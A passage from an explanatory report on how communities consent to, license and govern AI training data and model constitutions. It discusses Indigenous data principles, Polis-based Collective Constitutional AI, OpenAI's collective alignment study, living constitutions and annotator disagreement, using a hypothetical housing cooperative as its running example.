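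Nobody can foresee every use, so some consent will always be vague. *Respectful Handling of Data*, a course page on principles for Māori data, sensibly says that governance must be stronger when consent is less defined. If the cooperative's members agree only to "improving the assistant", they need a standing panel that can refuse particular improvements.

### Withdrawal after training

Someone can remove the widow's letter from a filing cabinet, but the committee can't simply subtract its influence from a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning spreads that influence across many thousands of numbers that the other 999 examples also adjust. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) lists withdrawal after training as an open problem. One of its cases is the TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative whose members can withdraw work from its archive but have no equivalent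 way to withdraw it from a model trained on that work.

The dependable remedy is to retrain without the example. That could be very expensive for the developer of a large model, but the cooperative can discard its small add-on and cheaply train a new one on the remaining 999 examples. To do so, it must have kept the examples, a record of who supplied each one, and access to the same base model. A hosted service may not provide that access for long, as OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning shows.

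Retraining does not change copies that other people already hold. It also fails if the committee based twenty more examples on the letter and kept no record of them. The Havasupai faced a similar limit, since the settlement terms that Sterling lists include returning the blood but not retracting the papers.

A group can still demand a good deal, preferably in writing before anyone collects anything:

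- a date by which a new version will leave the material out, and the old version will go out of service
- notice of the withdrawal to everyone known to hold a copy
- a block on answers about the subject in the meantime

It should also specify who may withdraw which material. The widow can withdraw her own letter, but a request to remove all 30 mourning examples should come from the sixty or someone they have chosen.

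The law helps groups less than it helps individuals. Choksi and colleagues note that people cannot currently transfer their right of erasure under the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, to the trustee of a data trust. The choirs' organizers may have avoided this problem by having solo singers, whose voices can identify them, authorize the intermediary to exercise their data rights under the UK version of the law. The singers presumably keep the rights themselves. Perry and colleagues point out that under the GDPR a community could consent to training and still have no real say over the model, as long as nobody can identify a person from it.

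### Principles, labels and licences

Much of the practical work on collective consent comes from Indigenous peoples, whose knowledge outsiders have often taken without asking. Their central demand is free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement given without pressure, before the work starts, and with knowledge of what it involves. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) describes this as both a collective and an individual right, and extends it to the policies for collecting data. A developer who follows it has to approach both the group's governing body and the contributors before designing the collection. Whether anyone can enforce it depends on local law and on what the developer has signed.

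The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to complement FAIR, an earlier set of open science principles for making data easy to find and reuse, which does not address who benefits. The Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as high-level guidance and a minimum standard for both existing data and new projects. Where a people has its own rules, those come first. CARE has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so a developer who endorses it faces no penalty for ignoring it unless a funder, institution or contract makes it binding.

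First Nations in Canada developed one of those local sets of rules, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), in 1998. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) describes it as a tool that every First Nation can use to assert its right to decide how others collect, use and share its information. Requirements for users vary because each Nation applies its own laws, policies and processes, as ARMA Magazine's *Respecting First Nations Data Sovereignty in Records and Information Management* explains. Possession makes the other three principles easier to enforce, because a Nation that holds its own files can refuse a request for them but may have to sue to block access if they are on a university's server.

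Local Contexts labels are digital tags that a community attaches to cultural material or research data to show where it came from and how others should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in northeastern North America, have them on 1890 wax-cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes others that record whether a community has set consent conditions or is open to commercial use. The labels are not legally enforceable, so they mainly help institutions that already want to behave well. They also stay with the data, and someone who downloads a model trained on labelled recordings may never see them. (A standard for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, published by the engineering body IEEE in November 2025, may make such information more consistent.)

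Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, holds a large archive of recorded Māori speech and used speech recognition to build a transcription tool. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the broadcaster says it considers itself the data's guardian, not its owner. Its kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence requires users to respect the people the data came from and return any benefit to them. Te Hiku Media decides, according to Māori custom, who gets access. It declined to release everything openly because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, while others could exploit it.

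The version for its language-processing service has the most legal force. Kukutai reports that this version bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Everyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement. A contract like this doesn't bind someone who obtains the data another way, so it works best when the group keeps the data and the model on its own computers. Kukutai adds that New Zealand's Privacy Act recognizes no collective privacy right, and that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

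A housing cooperative can copy an Indigenous people's method by keeping the files, running the model itself, and requiring outsiders to sign an agreement before they use either, but it cannot claim the same rights.

### What three disability organizations chose

Choksi and colleagues tested how fully a licence can express a group's wishes. The three organizations each selected 400 photographs that showed their community as they wanted others to see it. The three project leads attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright and data governance. In one exercise, they imagined their photographs as a library and wrote its borrowing rules. Each lead then spent an hour drafting a licence with a facilitator and a worksheet, thinking aloud as they worked.

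The worksheet started from two standard Creative Commons licences. CC0 places no restrictions on reuse. CC BY-SA requires credit, and anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence. The leads could then add, reject or rewrite clauses on attribution, allowed uses, restrictions, sharing and community values.

All three organizations chose CC BY-SA because they associated it with more community control, but the clauses they added differed widely. The Kenyan lead allowed AI training and accessibility work but banned any modification of the photographs. The lead had seen people turn pictures of disabled people into memes, and many of the organization's members are children. The second organization was open to most uses that supported its values, possibly including commercial ones, but banned facial recognition, re-identification and discriminatory profiling. The dwarfism organization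 excluded the media, for-profit companies, and the entire pharmaceutical and entertainment sectors. It had long refused to let anyone use its material to market corrective treatments, and its licence states that its members "do not wish to be altered or changed."

Some of these clauses conflict with the underlying licence. CC BY-SA allows anyone to adapt the material and use it commercially, as stated in the worksheet, yet one organization banned modification and another banned for-profit users. A company that sees the CC BY-SA tag could reasonably believe it has permissions that the added clauses remove.

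The leads' doubts were mostly about enforcement. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions", and whether the data's owner or the hosting platform would check that users complied. The lead of the dwarfism organization took some comfort from the thought that people on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, are used to licences. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence can't stop someone who ignores it, but think it gives a group some basis for contesting misuse. They want platforms to handle takedown requests and log who uses the data.

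The study is weaker evidence of collective consent. In each organization, one project lead made the choices, and one of these leads worried about leading the community astray. The organizations had also signed paid contracts that called for open publication of the finished datasets, so the sessions dealt with the terms of publication, not whether to publish.

### Who controls the trained model

Perry and colleagues argue that even well-run projects give people control only over their data. They distinguish storage (who holds the files), circulation (the terms on which the files move) and learning (who may train a model, and who governs the result). They start from federated learning, in which many devices jointly train a model without sending their data to a central server. The organizer still usually keeps the model.

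The TRANSFER Data Trust does well on the first two. Each artist's studio keeps its own archive, members vote every quarter on who looks after the shared system, and the trust redistributes a commission on sales each year. The choirs' trust went further and got consent to training. But according to Perry and colleagues, the choirs do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition. Certifying that developers licensed their training data, as the non-profit Fairly Trained does, does not settle those questions either.

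Their argument draws on published cases rather than a study of what the singers thought, and it slightly understates the choirs' role. The licence vote covered the model as well as the dataset, and Ding and colleagues planned to use the results in negotiations with the AI developers. In Arnstein's terms this is still consultation, because someone else would strike the deal, so the main point holds for the choirs.

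Te Hiku Media, however, built its own tools, so it controls access to the tools as well as the recordings. It can do this because it has technical staff, funding and decades of trust among the people it recorded. The cooperative needs far less because its model is a small add-on to someone else's. Its general meeting could decide who keeps the add-on, who may copy it, and when to delete it.

Someone would then have to carry out those decisions year after year. Perry and colleagues warn that when stewardship is unpaid, it falls to whoever can afford to do it. In a housing cooperative, that probably means the few members who already come to every meeting.

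## How have groups written rules for a model, and who made the decisions?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and then trained a model on the answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. They published the votes, the merged statements and the finished constitution, so readers can trace each decision and see who made it.

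### Choosing the people

The organizers first decided to seek rules from US adults, partly because several organizers lived in the United States and knew it well. PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not cover some other categories, such as race, so the organizers could not match on those.

They also required participants to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the last month and to have read news about it in the last four months. Pilots without this filter had produced more spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much lower bar than having recently discussed it and read about it, so they sampled adults who already followed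 the subject.

### Seed statements

Participants used a modified version of Polis, open-source software for collecting opinions online that became well known after activists in Taiwan adopted it in 2014 and 2015. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on, but cannot reply to one another.

The organizer of a Polis conversation usually opens it with statements of their own, called seeds. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations and found that the median organizer wrote 23 seeds. Huang and colleagues wrote 21, having found in pilots without seeds that people were often confused about what to propose. Seven were inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were deliberately written to conflict, such as one instructing the AI to put the common good above individual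 preferences and another instructing it to put individual liberty above collective welfare.

At least six of the 21 seed statements appear in the finished constitution in nearly the same words, including four of the seven inspired by Anthropic's document. One of those four is the rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Huang and colleagues still think the seeds made little difference, because 275 statements were eventually open for voting and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

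Participants might have proposed these rules anyway, and putting a rule on the ballot does not guarantee that it will win. In Gelauff's data, about 70% of opening seeds won a majority, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote. Huang and colleagues later found that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. Because the organizers had put some of Anthropic's ideas on the ballot themselves, this overlap is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it would otherwise be.

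### Moderation

Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could write a statement, which reduced repetition and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the organizers kept 275. The organizers applied criteria they had set in advance, based on published guidelines for Polis, and removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where possible, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it.

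The irrelevance criterion left them the most room for judgement. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution could not give the model the means to report anything. This was a sensible technical reason, but the person who wrote the statement may have meant that an assistant should not help to conceal a crime, and that value was lost when the statement was removed. A cooperative could avoid this by asking the writer what they meant.

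Polis makes such decisions hard to trace. According to Gelauff, participants are not told whether a moderator accepted or rejected their statement. An organizer who wants to correct a statement has to reject it and submit a new one, and the exported data do not show that the new one replaced the old. Gelauff recommends that organizers settle their policy on new statements before opening the conversation, and document it.

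### How Polis measures agreement

The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, which is the number of votes divided by the number of statements submitted.) A typical participant voted on about one in seven of the 275 statements. The Polis software chose which ones, and it showed new statements and those that people agreed with more often. Gelauff calculates that, under the formula then in use, a statement that all of its first ten voters had agreed with was 121 times as likely to come up next as one that all ten had rejected, other things being equal.

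Polis then groups people who vote alike. It turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills in the average vote for any statement the person did not see. It reduces these rows to points on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar votes are close together, and sorts the points into two to five clusters, which are the opinion groups. Polis generally leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

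The organizers ranked statements by a score called group-aware consensus. Huang and colleagues define it as the probability that a random member of a group agrees with the statement, multiplied across all the groups. Polis estimates each probability from the votes, so the full formula is

GAC = the product, over all opinion groups, of (1 + agree votes) / (2 + votes cast)

The added 1 and 2 make every group's estimate start at one half, so a few votes cannot push it to 0 or 1. Passes count as votes cast, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

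Suppose 100 members of the cooperative vote on two proposed rules, and Polis finds one group of 80 and another of 20.

| Proposed rule | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors must leave by ten at night, whatever the occasion | 72 agree | 6 agree | 78% | 73/82 × 7/22 ≈ 0.28 |
| Tell your neighbours if visitors will be staying late | 64 agree | 16 agree | 80% | 65/82 × 17/22 ≈ 0.61 |

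Both rules would pass easily in an ordinary vote, with almost the same support. The group-aware score is lower for the first rule because most of the smaller group objects to it.

Even the second rule would have failed in the American project, where the cut-off was 0.723. Polis found two groups there, so a statement needed about 85% support in each. If it had found five, the same score would have required about 94% in each. The number of groups therefore matters a great deal, and it depends partly on earlier groupings, because Polis regroups people as votes come in and starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the participants in 112 conversations using only the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of them and usually went up.

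Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. But outsiders cannot reproduce the reported groups from the data Polis exports, so they cannot fully check a score that depends on those groups. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by publishing their own calculations with the votes.

### Minorities that the software does not find

Group-aware consensus is meant to protect minorities. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, without knowing who they are, so the method can protect a minority only if its members' votes set them apart as a group.

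Suppose all 600 members of the cooperative vote on 100 statements, and pets divide them most. Polis finds two groups of 300, one in favour of dogs and one against, with 30 of the sixty in each. The sixty all reject the rule that visitors must leave by ten, and the other 540 all accept it. Each group has 270 members who agree, so the rule scores (271/302)², or about 0.81, well above the American cut-off. If Polis had put the sixty in their own group, the same votes would have produced a score of about 0.02.

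Caputo calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description is unfair when the opinion groups match the real divisions in a community, but it is accurate in this example, because the sixty would have to vote differently from their neighbours on many subjects before the formula protected them on the one they care about most.

An organizer who already knows about a minority can calculate its support separately. Polis allows statements about the voter, such as "I currently own a cat", so the cooperative could use one to ask whether a member observes the mourning customs, but members would then have to identify themselves. Huang and colleagues chose not to break their results down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly because they did not want to claim to speak for any particular group. That was reasonable with 1,002 strangers, but in a building where everyone knows there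 is a minority of sixty, leaving out the question would do much less to protect privacy and would hide much more about what the minority supports.

### From statements to principles

The organizers next decided how many statements to keep. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95, so the number of ideas in the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas they kept.

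They did this for practical reasons. They were using Anthropic's training method unchanged and thought it more likely to work with a constitution of similar length, which would also make the two models easier to compare. They acknowledged that there was no true cut-off and that they could instead have kept every statement and given more weight to those with higher scores.

Three people then merged similar statements, working separately at first and settling their differences by consensus. They reduced ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. Merging keeps an idea from gaining influence because many people typed it, but it also removes some evidence of what people care about most. Anthropic's constitution was not condensed this way, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

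Finally, the organizers turned the statements into training instructions. The training method compares answers, so each instruction had to be a comparison. "AI should never control humans" and two similar statements became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." The organizers tried to change as little as possible, but the rewording altered the meaning. The participants had asked for a prohibition, while the instruction only ranks answers, so the model learns to prefer one even when both are bad.

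The finished public constitution had 75 principles. It emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's constitution did, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Four people did the whole conversion: Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic. Huang and Siddarth had also run the consultation. The 1,002 participants were not asked to approve the final list.

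The participants could propose rules and vote on them, but they could not choose the other participants, overrule a moderator, change the cut-off or correct the final wording. A certifier could confirm where almost every principle came from, but not that the participants had authority to speak for the country, because nobody had appointed them to do so. Huang and colleagues avoid presenting the result as the will of the US public.

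### Training and testing the model

Anthropic trained one model with the public's constitution and another with the company's own. Everything else was the same, down to the random seeds, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not give it enough information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who chatted with both had little preference between them.

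In another test, the researchers compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model, though trained on Americans' rules, matched every political group slightly less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which a public that values impartiality might well want. It was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

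These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct measure of this. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The constitution also had no rule for conflicts between principles, so the organizers left those decisions to the model. In the cooperative, the model would have to decide whenever a rule about quiet conflicts with a rule about compassion.

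### Community Models

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) then built Community Models, a version that any group can use. Members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and the constitution includes only those with high support in every opinion group. CIP tried it with several partners and describes three in detail.

A group of Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Their constitution stressed knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and explanations with local examples. Nigerian social media influencers wanted help with the ethics of privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. Their model was supposed to warn them of possible ethical red lines, respect the country's many cultures and religions, and suggest solutions from the community before outside ones.

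The Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms, had the most distinctive requests. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so the standard advice to talk to a professional can put a former prisoner at risk. The members wanted a model that accounted for this risk and for the psychological effects of long imprisonment, and that always recommended legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP doubts that a panel of outside experts would have thought of the last rule. CIP is probably right, and this is the project's best argument for asking a community directly.

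Community Models has the model consult a constitution each time it answers, instead of fine-tuning it. The model analyses the question in light of the constitution, drafts an answer, then checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees it. A group can therefore change a principle without retraining the model. If the widow withdrew her letter from a constitution of this kind, someone could delete the sentence based on it. The disadvantages are that every answer takes several steps and that members and certifiers have no training examples to inspect. They can read the rules, but they have to question the model to find out how it interprets them.

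All three communities finished their constitutions, though the members made little use of the models. CIP concluded that people readily agree on values such as fairness and respect, but find it much harder to say what those values look like in an answer or where existing models fall short. It suggests starting with questions that ordinary chatbots get wrong for the community, and planning from the start how the finished model will reach its users.

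For the cooperative, that would mean starting with a real complaint about a mourning visit and a chatbot's bad reply to it. The Second Life members' advice about parole officers came from this kind of problem. A general request for values might have produced "be supportive", which would not have helped.

The account by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) omits how many people took part in each community and who decided that they could speak for it. CIP's *Community Model Library* lists each published model with a name, a version number and a short description. The Second Life model appears in the same list as one based on quotations from the film director David Lynch and another that gives advice in the form of poetry. That is fine for a library of experiments, but a visitor cannot tell from the list whether a description such as "we are a group of journalists" comes from a vote of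 the members or from one person.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI consulted the public quite differently in 2025. It already had a Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

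The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between five and 20 prompts, with four possible answers to each, and ranked the answers and explained the ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. (In 2026 OpenAI released these criteria as a dataset, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe.)

This method avoids the vagueness that CIP ran into, because people judge actual answers. But it gives the company more control over the agenda. Hitzig and colleagues explain that the prompts were developed from a dozen principles already in the Model Spec. Someone who thought the document had missed a subject had little chance to say so. Participants also never saw the criteria that others had written, so a good suggestion could not gather support the way a statement can on Polis.

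OpenAI compared the participants' preferences with its own rules by having a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' preferences about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that much of the Spec is open to interpretation and that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

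OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

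OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, includes the wording of one adopted change. The old text allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic, politician or party.

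OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that many participants supported. The first was to let the model tailor political content more closely to its audience. OpenAI saw too great a risk of individual targeting on a large scale, so it only clarified its existing rule. The second was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this in principle, but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

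OpenAI had a reasonable case for declining. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored message may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million. OpenAI also had information about misuse and its own products that participants lacked. But it wrote the rules, selected the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, along with the concern that people may not see a largely automated process as legitimate. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, and a certifier could not describe the resulting Spec as approved by the participants.

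### What happens to disagreements

In the American project and in Community Models, a rule that divides the opinion groups does not get into the constitution. The rule that visitors must leave by ten scored 0.28 in the example above, so it would be dropped. The opposite rule, that mourners may receive visitors late into the evening, might be dropped too. If 18 of the smaller group and 30 of the larger one agreed with it, it would score about 0.33. The constitution would then leave out the question the cooperative most needed to answer, and the assistant would answer a bereaved family from whatever the base model had learned from other people's writing.

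In 2026, Beltoft and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark proposed living constitutions, with a national model for Denmark in mind. Citizens and developers would keep revising the model's constitution. Any citizen could suggest a provision, and a committee would decide whether to adopt it and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined.

A provision is settled when the committee agrees on a text and nobody has a serious objection. Beltoft and colleagues expect most of the document to be settled, including anything based on human rights.

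A provision is contested when people acting in good faith still disagree after discussing it, and the minority's wording then sits beside the majority's with equal standing. The disagreement must belong to a constituency and be about values, not facts that evidence could settle. Whoever wants the label has to show that the case qualifies, so that the committee cannot use it to avoid hard decisions. Each version carries a record of who proposed it and why. The committee reviews these entries regularly and can mark a provision as settled if the disagreement fades, or make the minority's version the main one.

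A provision of the constitution is underdetermined when it is deliberately left open. The main example is a model that operates in several countries with conflicting laws. The constitution can require the model to act lawfully but cannot specify in advance which country's law will apply.

In the cooperative, the rule against threatening a neighbour would be settled. The limit on late visitors after a death would probably be contested. Whether a bereaved family's guests count as lodgers could be left underdetermined if the answer depends on the wording of each lease.

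Beltoft and colleagues suggest several ways the assistant could respond when a member asks about a contested rule. It could describe both positions, follow the main version by default while keeping the other available for settings where it fits, or refer the question to a person. They think different provisions need different treatment and would not fix the choice in the constitution. This is sensible, but it leaves an important decision to whoever trains and runs the model. If the assistant always followed the main version, the sixty would have no influence on its answers despite their formally equal standing.

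### The simulation and its limits

If anyone can propose provisions, so can people who want to do damage. Beltoft and colleagues built their computer simulation to test the effect of such people. In the standard version, developers hold 25 of the committee's 50 seats and all act in good faith, and citizens drawn at random fill the other 25. If half of all citizens are hostile, about 12 or 13 committee members will be too, leaving well-meaning people with roughly 75% of the seats. The paper's main claim, that the process can withstand 50% bad actors, refers to this case.

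The assumptions about voting explain why the process holds up. A hostile member votes for a harmful provision 95% of the time, and an honest one does so by mistake 15% of the time. With an average of 12.5 hostile and 37.5 honest members, the expected vote for a harmful provision is 12.5 × 0.95 + 37.5 × 0.15, or 17.5, which is below the 25 votes it needs.

Beltoft and colleagues ran each version 30 times and counted a run as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. When up to 55% of citizens were hostile and tried to get harmful provisions adopted, at least 95% of runs succeeded. At 60%, only about 2% of the provisions in the typical run were harmful, but more than a quarter of the runs failed. A community goes through the process only once, so it cannot count on getting the typical result.

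Other hostile citizens tried to clog the process by disputing every provision they reviewed. The constitution stayed mostly harmless until they made up more than 80% of the population, but good proposals got stuck behind the false disputes. There was a backlog even when every citizen was honest, with 465 items waiting at the end and only 77% of the harmless proposals adopted. Citizens submit 20 proposals in each round and the committee can deal with only 20 items, so a single dispute puts it behind. A cooperative with a volunteer committee can expect the same trouble even if none of its members are hostile.

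The simulation is a useful check on the voting arithmetic but a poor guide to how a real community would behave. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that its results depend on probabilities they chose, and they have not tried the process with real citizens or trained a model on the outcome. The simulation also gives each provision a hidden label of harmful or not harmful. This makes sense for sabotage but not for most arguments about values, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

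The more serious problem for the cooperative is that real neighbours often make the same mistake for the same reason. In the simulation, honest members make mistakes independently, so the mistakes largely cancel out in a committee of 50. If nobody on a committee drawn from the 540 knows what a mourning visit involves, its members may all vote for the ten o'clock rule in good faith, instead of each erring at random 15% of the time. Adding more well-meaning members would not help.

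Recording the minority's version would help a little, because a later committee could still find it. Beltoft and colleagues point out that if a constitution contains only the winning texts, readers can't use it to check whether one side has captured the process. If it also included the losing versions, an auditor could see whether the sixty's wording had lost repeatedly across editions and ask why.

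## Does the dataset reflect the whole community or only its most active members?

A committee can record the sixty members' wording only if it hears from them. The easiest members to hear from are those who post on the message board, answer surveys and come to meetings, and they may not want the same things as the other members.

Who counts as "everyone else" depends on the target population, meaning all the people whose norms the dataset is meant to express. If the cooperative's dataset is meant to express the members' values, the target population is the 600 members. If it is meant to express how people live in the building, the lodgers and grown-up children count too. The sampling frame is the list from which the committee picks people to ask, and the obvious choice here is the membership roll. Coverage error arises when the frame and the target population don't match. The roll may still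 list someone who moved out in March, which does little harm, but it contains no lodgers. A survey of people on the roll therefore can't support a claim about how people live in the building, however many of them answer.

Self-selection distorts results in a different way, because people decide for themselves whether to take part. Suppose 120 members regularly come to meetings and 480 don't. Seventy percent of the regulars want all visitors out by ten, compared with 30% of the others, so 38% of the whole membership wants the rule. The committee emails a survey to everyone. Half of the regulars reply but only one in eight of the others, so each group sends 60 replies, and 50% of the replies support the rule. The textbook margin of error for 120 replies is about 8 points, so the committee would conclude that true support was between 42% and 58%, a range that excludes the actual 38%.

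### How many members to ask

The remedy is to pick names from the roll at random and then keep after those people until nearly all of them have answered. The number of replies the committee needs, n, is

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), where n₀ = z²p(1 − p)/e²

N is the size of the population, and e is the margin of error the committee will accept. For the usual 95% confidence, z is 1.96, so about 95 of every 100 random samples would give an estimate within that margin of the true share. The share of members who hold the view is p. The committee doesn't know p in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. Dividing n₀ by the term in brackets applies the finite population correction, which lowers the required sample because each reply in a small group removes a noticeable part of the uncertainty.

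The cooperative needs 83 replies for a margin of error of 10 points (n₀ = 96) and 235 for a margin of 5 points. A town of 60,000 would need 96 and 382 for the same margins, so a smaller community needs fewer replies, but not in proportion to its size.

A random sample of 83 people will include only about eight of the sixty who hold mourning visits, and the margin of error for those eight alone is about 33 points. The survey could therefore measure opinion of the visits across the building fairly well while providing almost no information about what those sixty think.

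Oversampling means deliberately asking a larger share of a small group. If the committee gets replies from 40 of the sixty and 80 of the other 540, the margin of error is about 9 points for the sixty and 10 for the others. It can then reweight the replies to estimate the whole membership's view. Each reply from the sixty stands for 1.5 members (60 divided by 40), and each reply from the others stands for 6.75. Suppose 36 of the 40 favour late visiting after a death, but only 20 of the 80 do. The raw count is 56 out of 120, or 47%, while the weighted count is 189 out of 600, or 31.5%. The committee should publish the two groups' figures, 90% and 25%, beside the total, because the total alone again hides the sixty's view.

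Weighting can't correct for self-selection within a group. If most of the 40 are elders, counting each of them as 1.5 members gives the elders more influence and leaves the young widow who wants fewer visitors no better represented. The sixty would also have to identify themselves. Having the elders hand out the invitations would be an easy way to reach them, but probably the worst one.

### Disagreement among insiders

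Even a perfect sample of the sixty might not yield one answer. Three recent studies measured how far members of a group agree when they label text that concerns them. (They are not fully independent, since the computer scientist Christina Chance worked on all three.)

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of pride or friendship. They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each annotator judged social media posts containing a slur against their own group, from a set of 100 posts per slur. The annotators said, among other things, whether the use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech.

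The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. A score of 0.80 counts as high. Averaged over the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. No question scored above 0.33 for any slur.

Chance and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is real information about the communities rather than error. Their interviews offer some support. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, seeing it as belonging more to gay men. But the annotators had no training and saw the posts without context. Two people gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. They differed in their knowledge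 rather than their values. The low scores therefore reflect both disagreement about norms and confusion about the posts, and 21 people from AI research networks can't show how much of each exists in the wider communities.

The cooperative could separate the two by asking some members the same question again a few weeks later. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. If members contradict their own earlier answers about mourning visits as often as they contradict their neighbours' answers, the question is probably unclear.

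In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how insiders and outsiders rate toxicity. They took machine-written statements about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women, and had a language model add a surrounding conversation to many of them, for a total of 6,822 posts. They hired 828 annotators in the United States. For each post, three members of the group it discussed and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group.

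Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Usually the outsiders saw harm where the insiders saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. So a well-meaning majority can't correct for its ignorance just by being more careful. Agreement across all raters was moderate, with alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group.

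The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on different sets of labels and scored it against the insiders' verdicts on 669 posts it had not seen. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on insiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of everyone, and 72.3% with outsiders' labels. Suvarna and colleagues take this as a reason to treat insiders' labels as the standard. The improvement over outsiders' labels is worthwhile. But insiders' labels beat the majority vote by only about two posts out of 669, and they had an advantage because insiders also supplied the correct answers.

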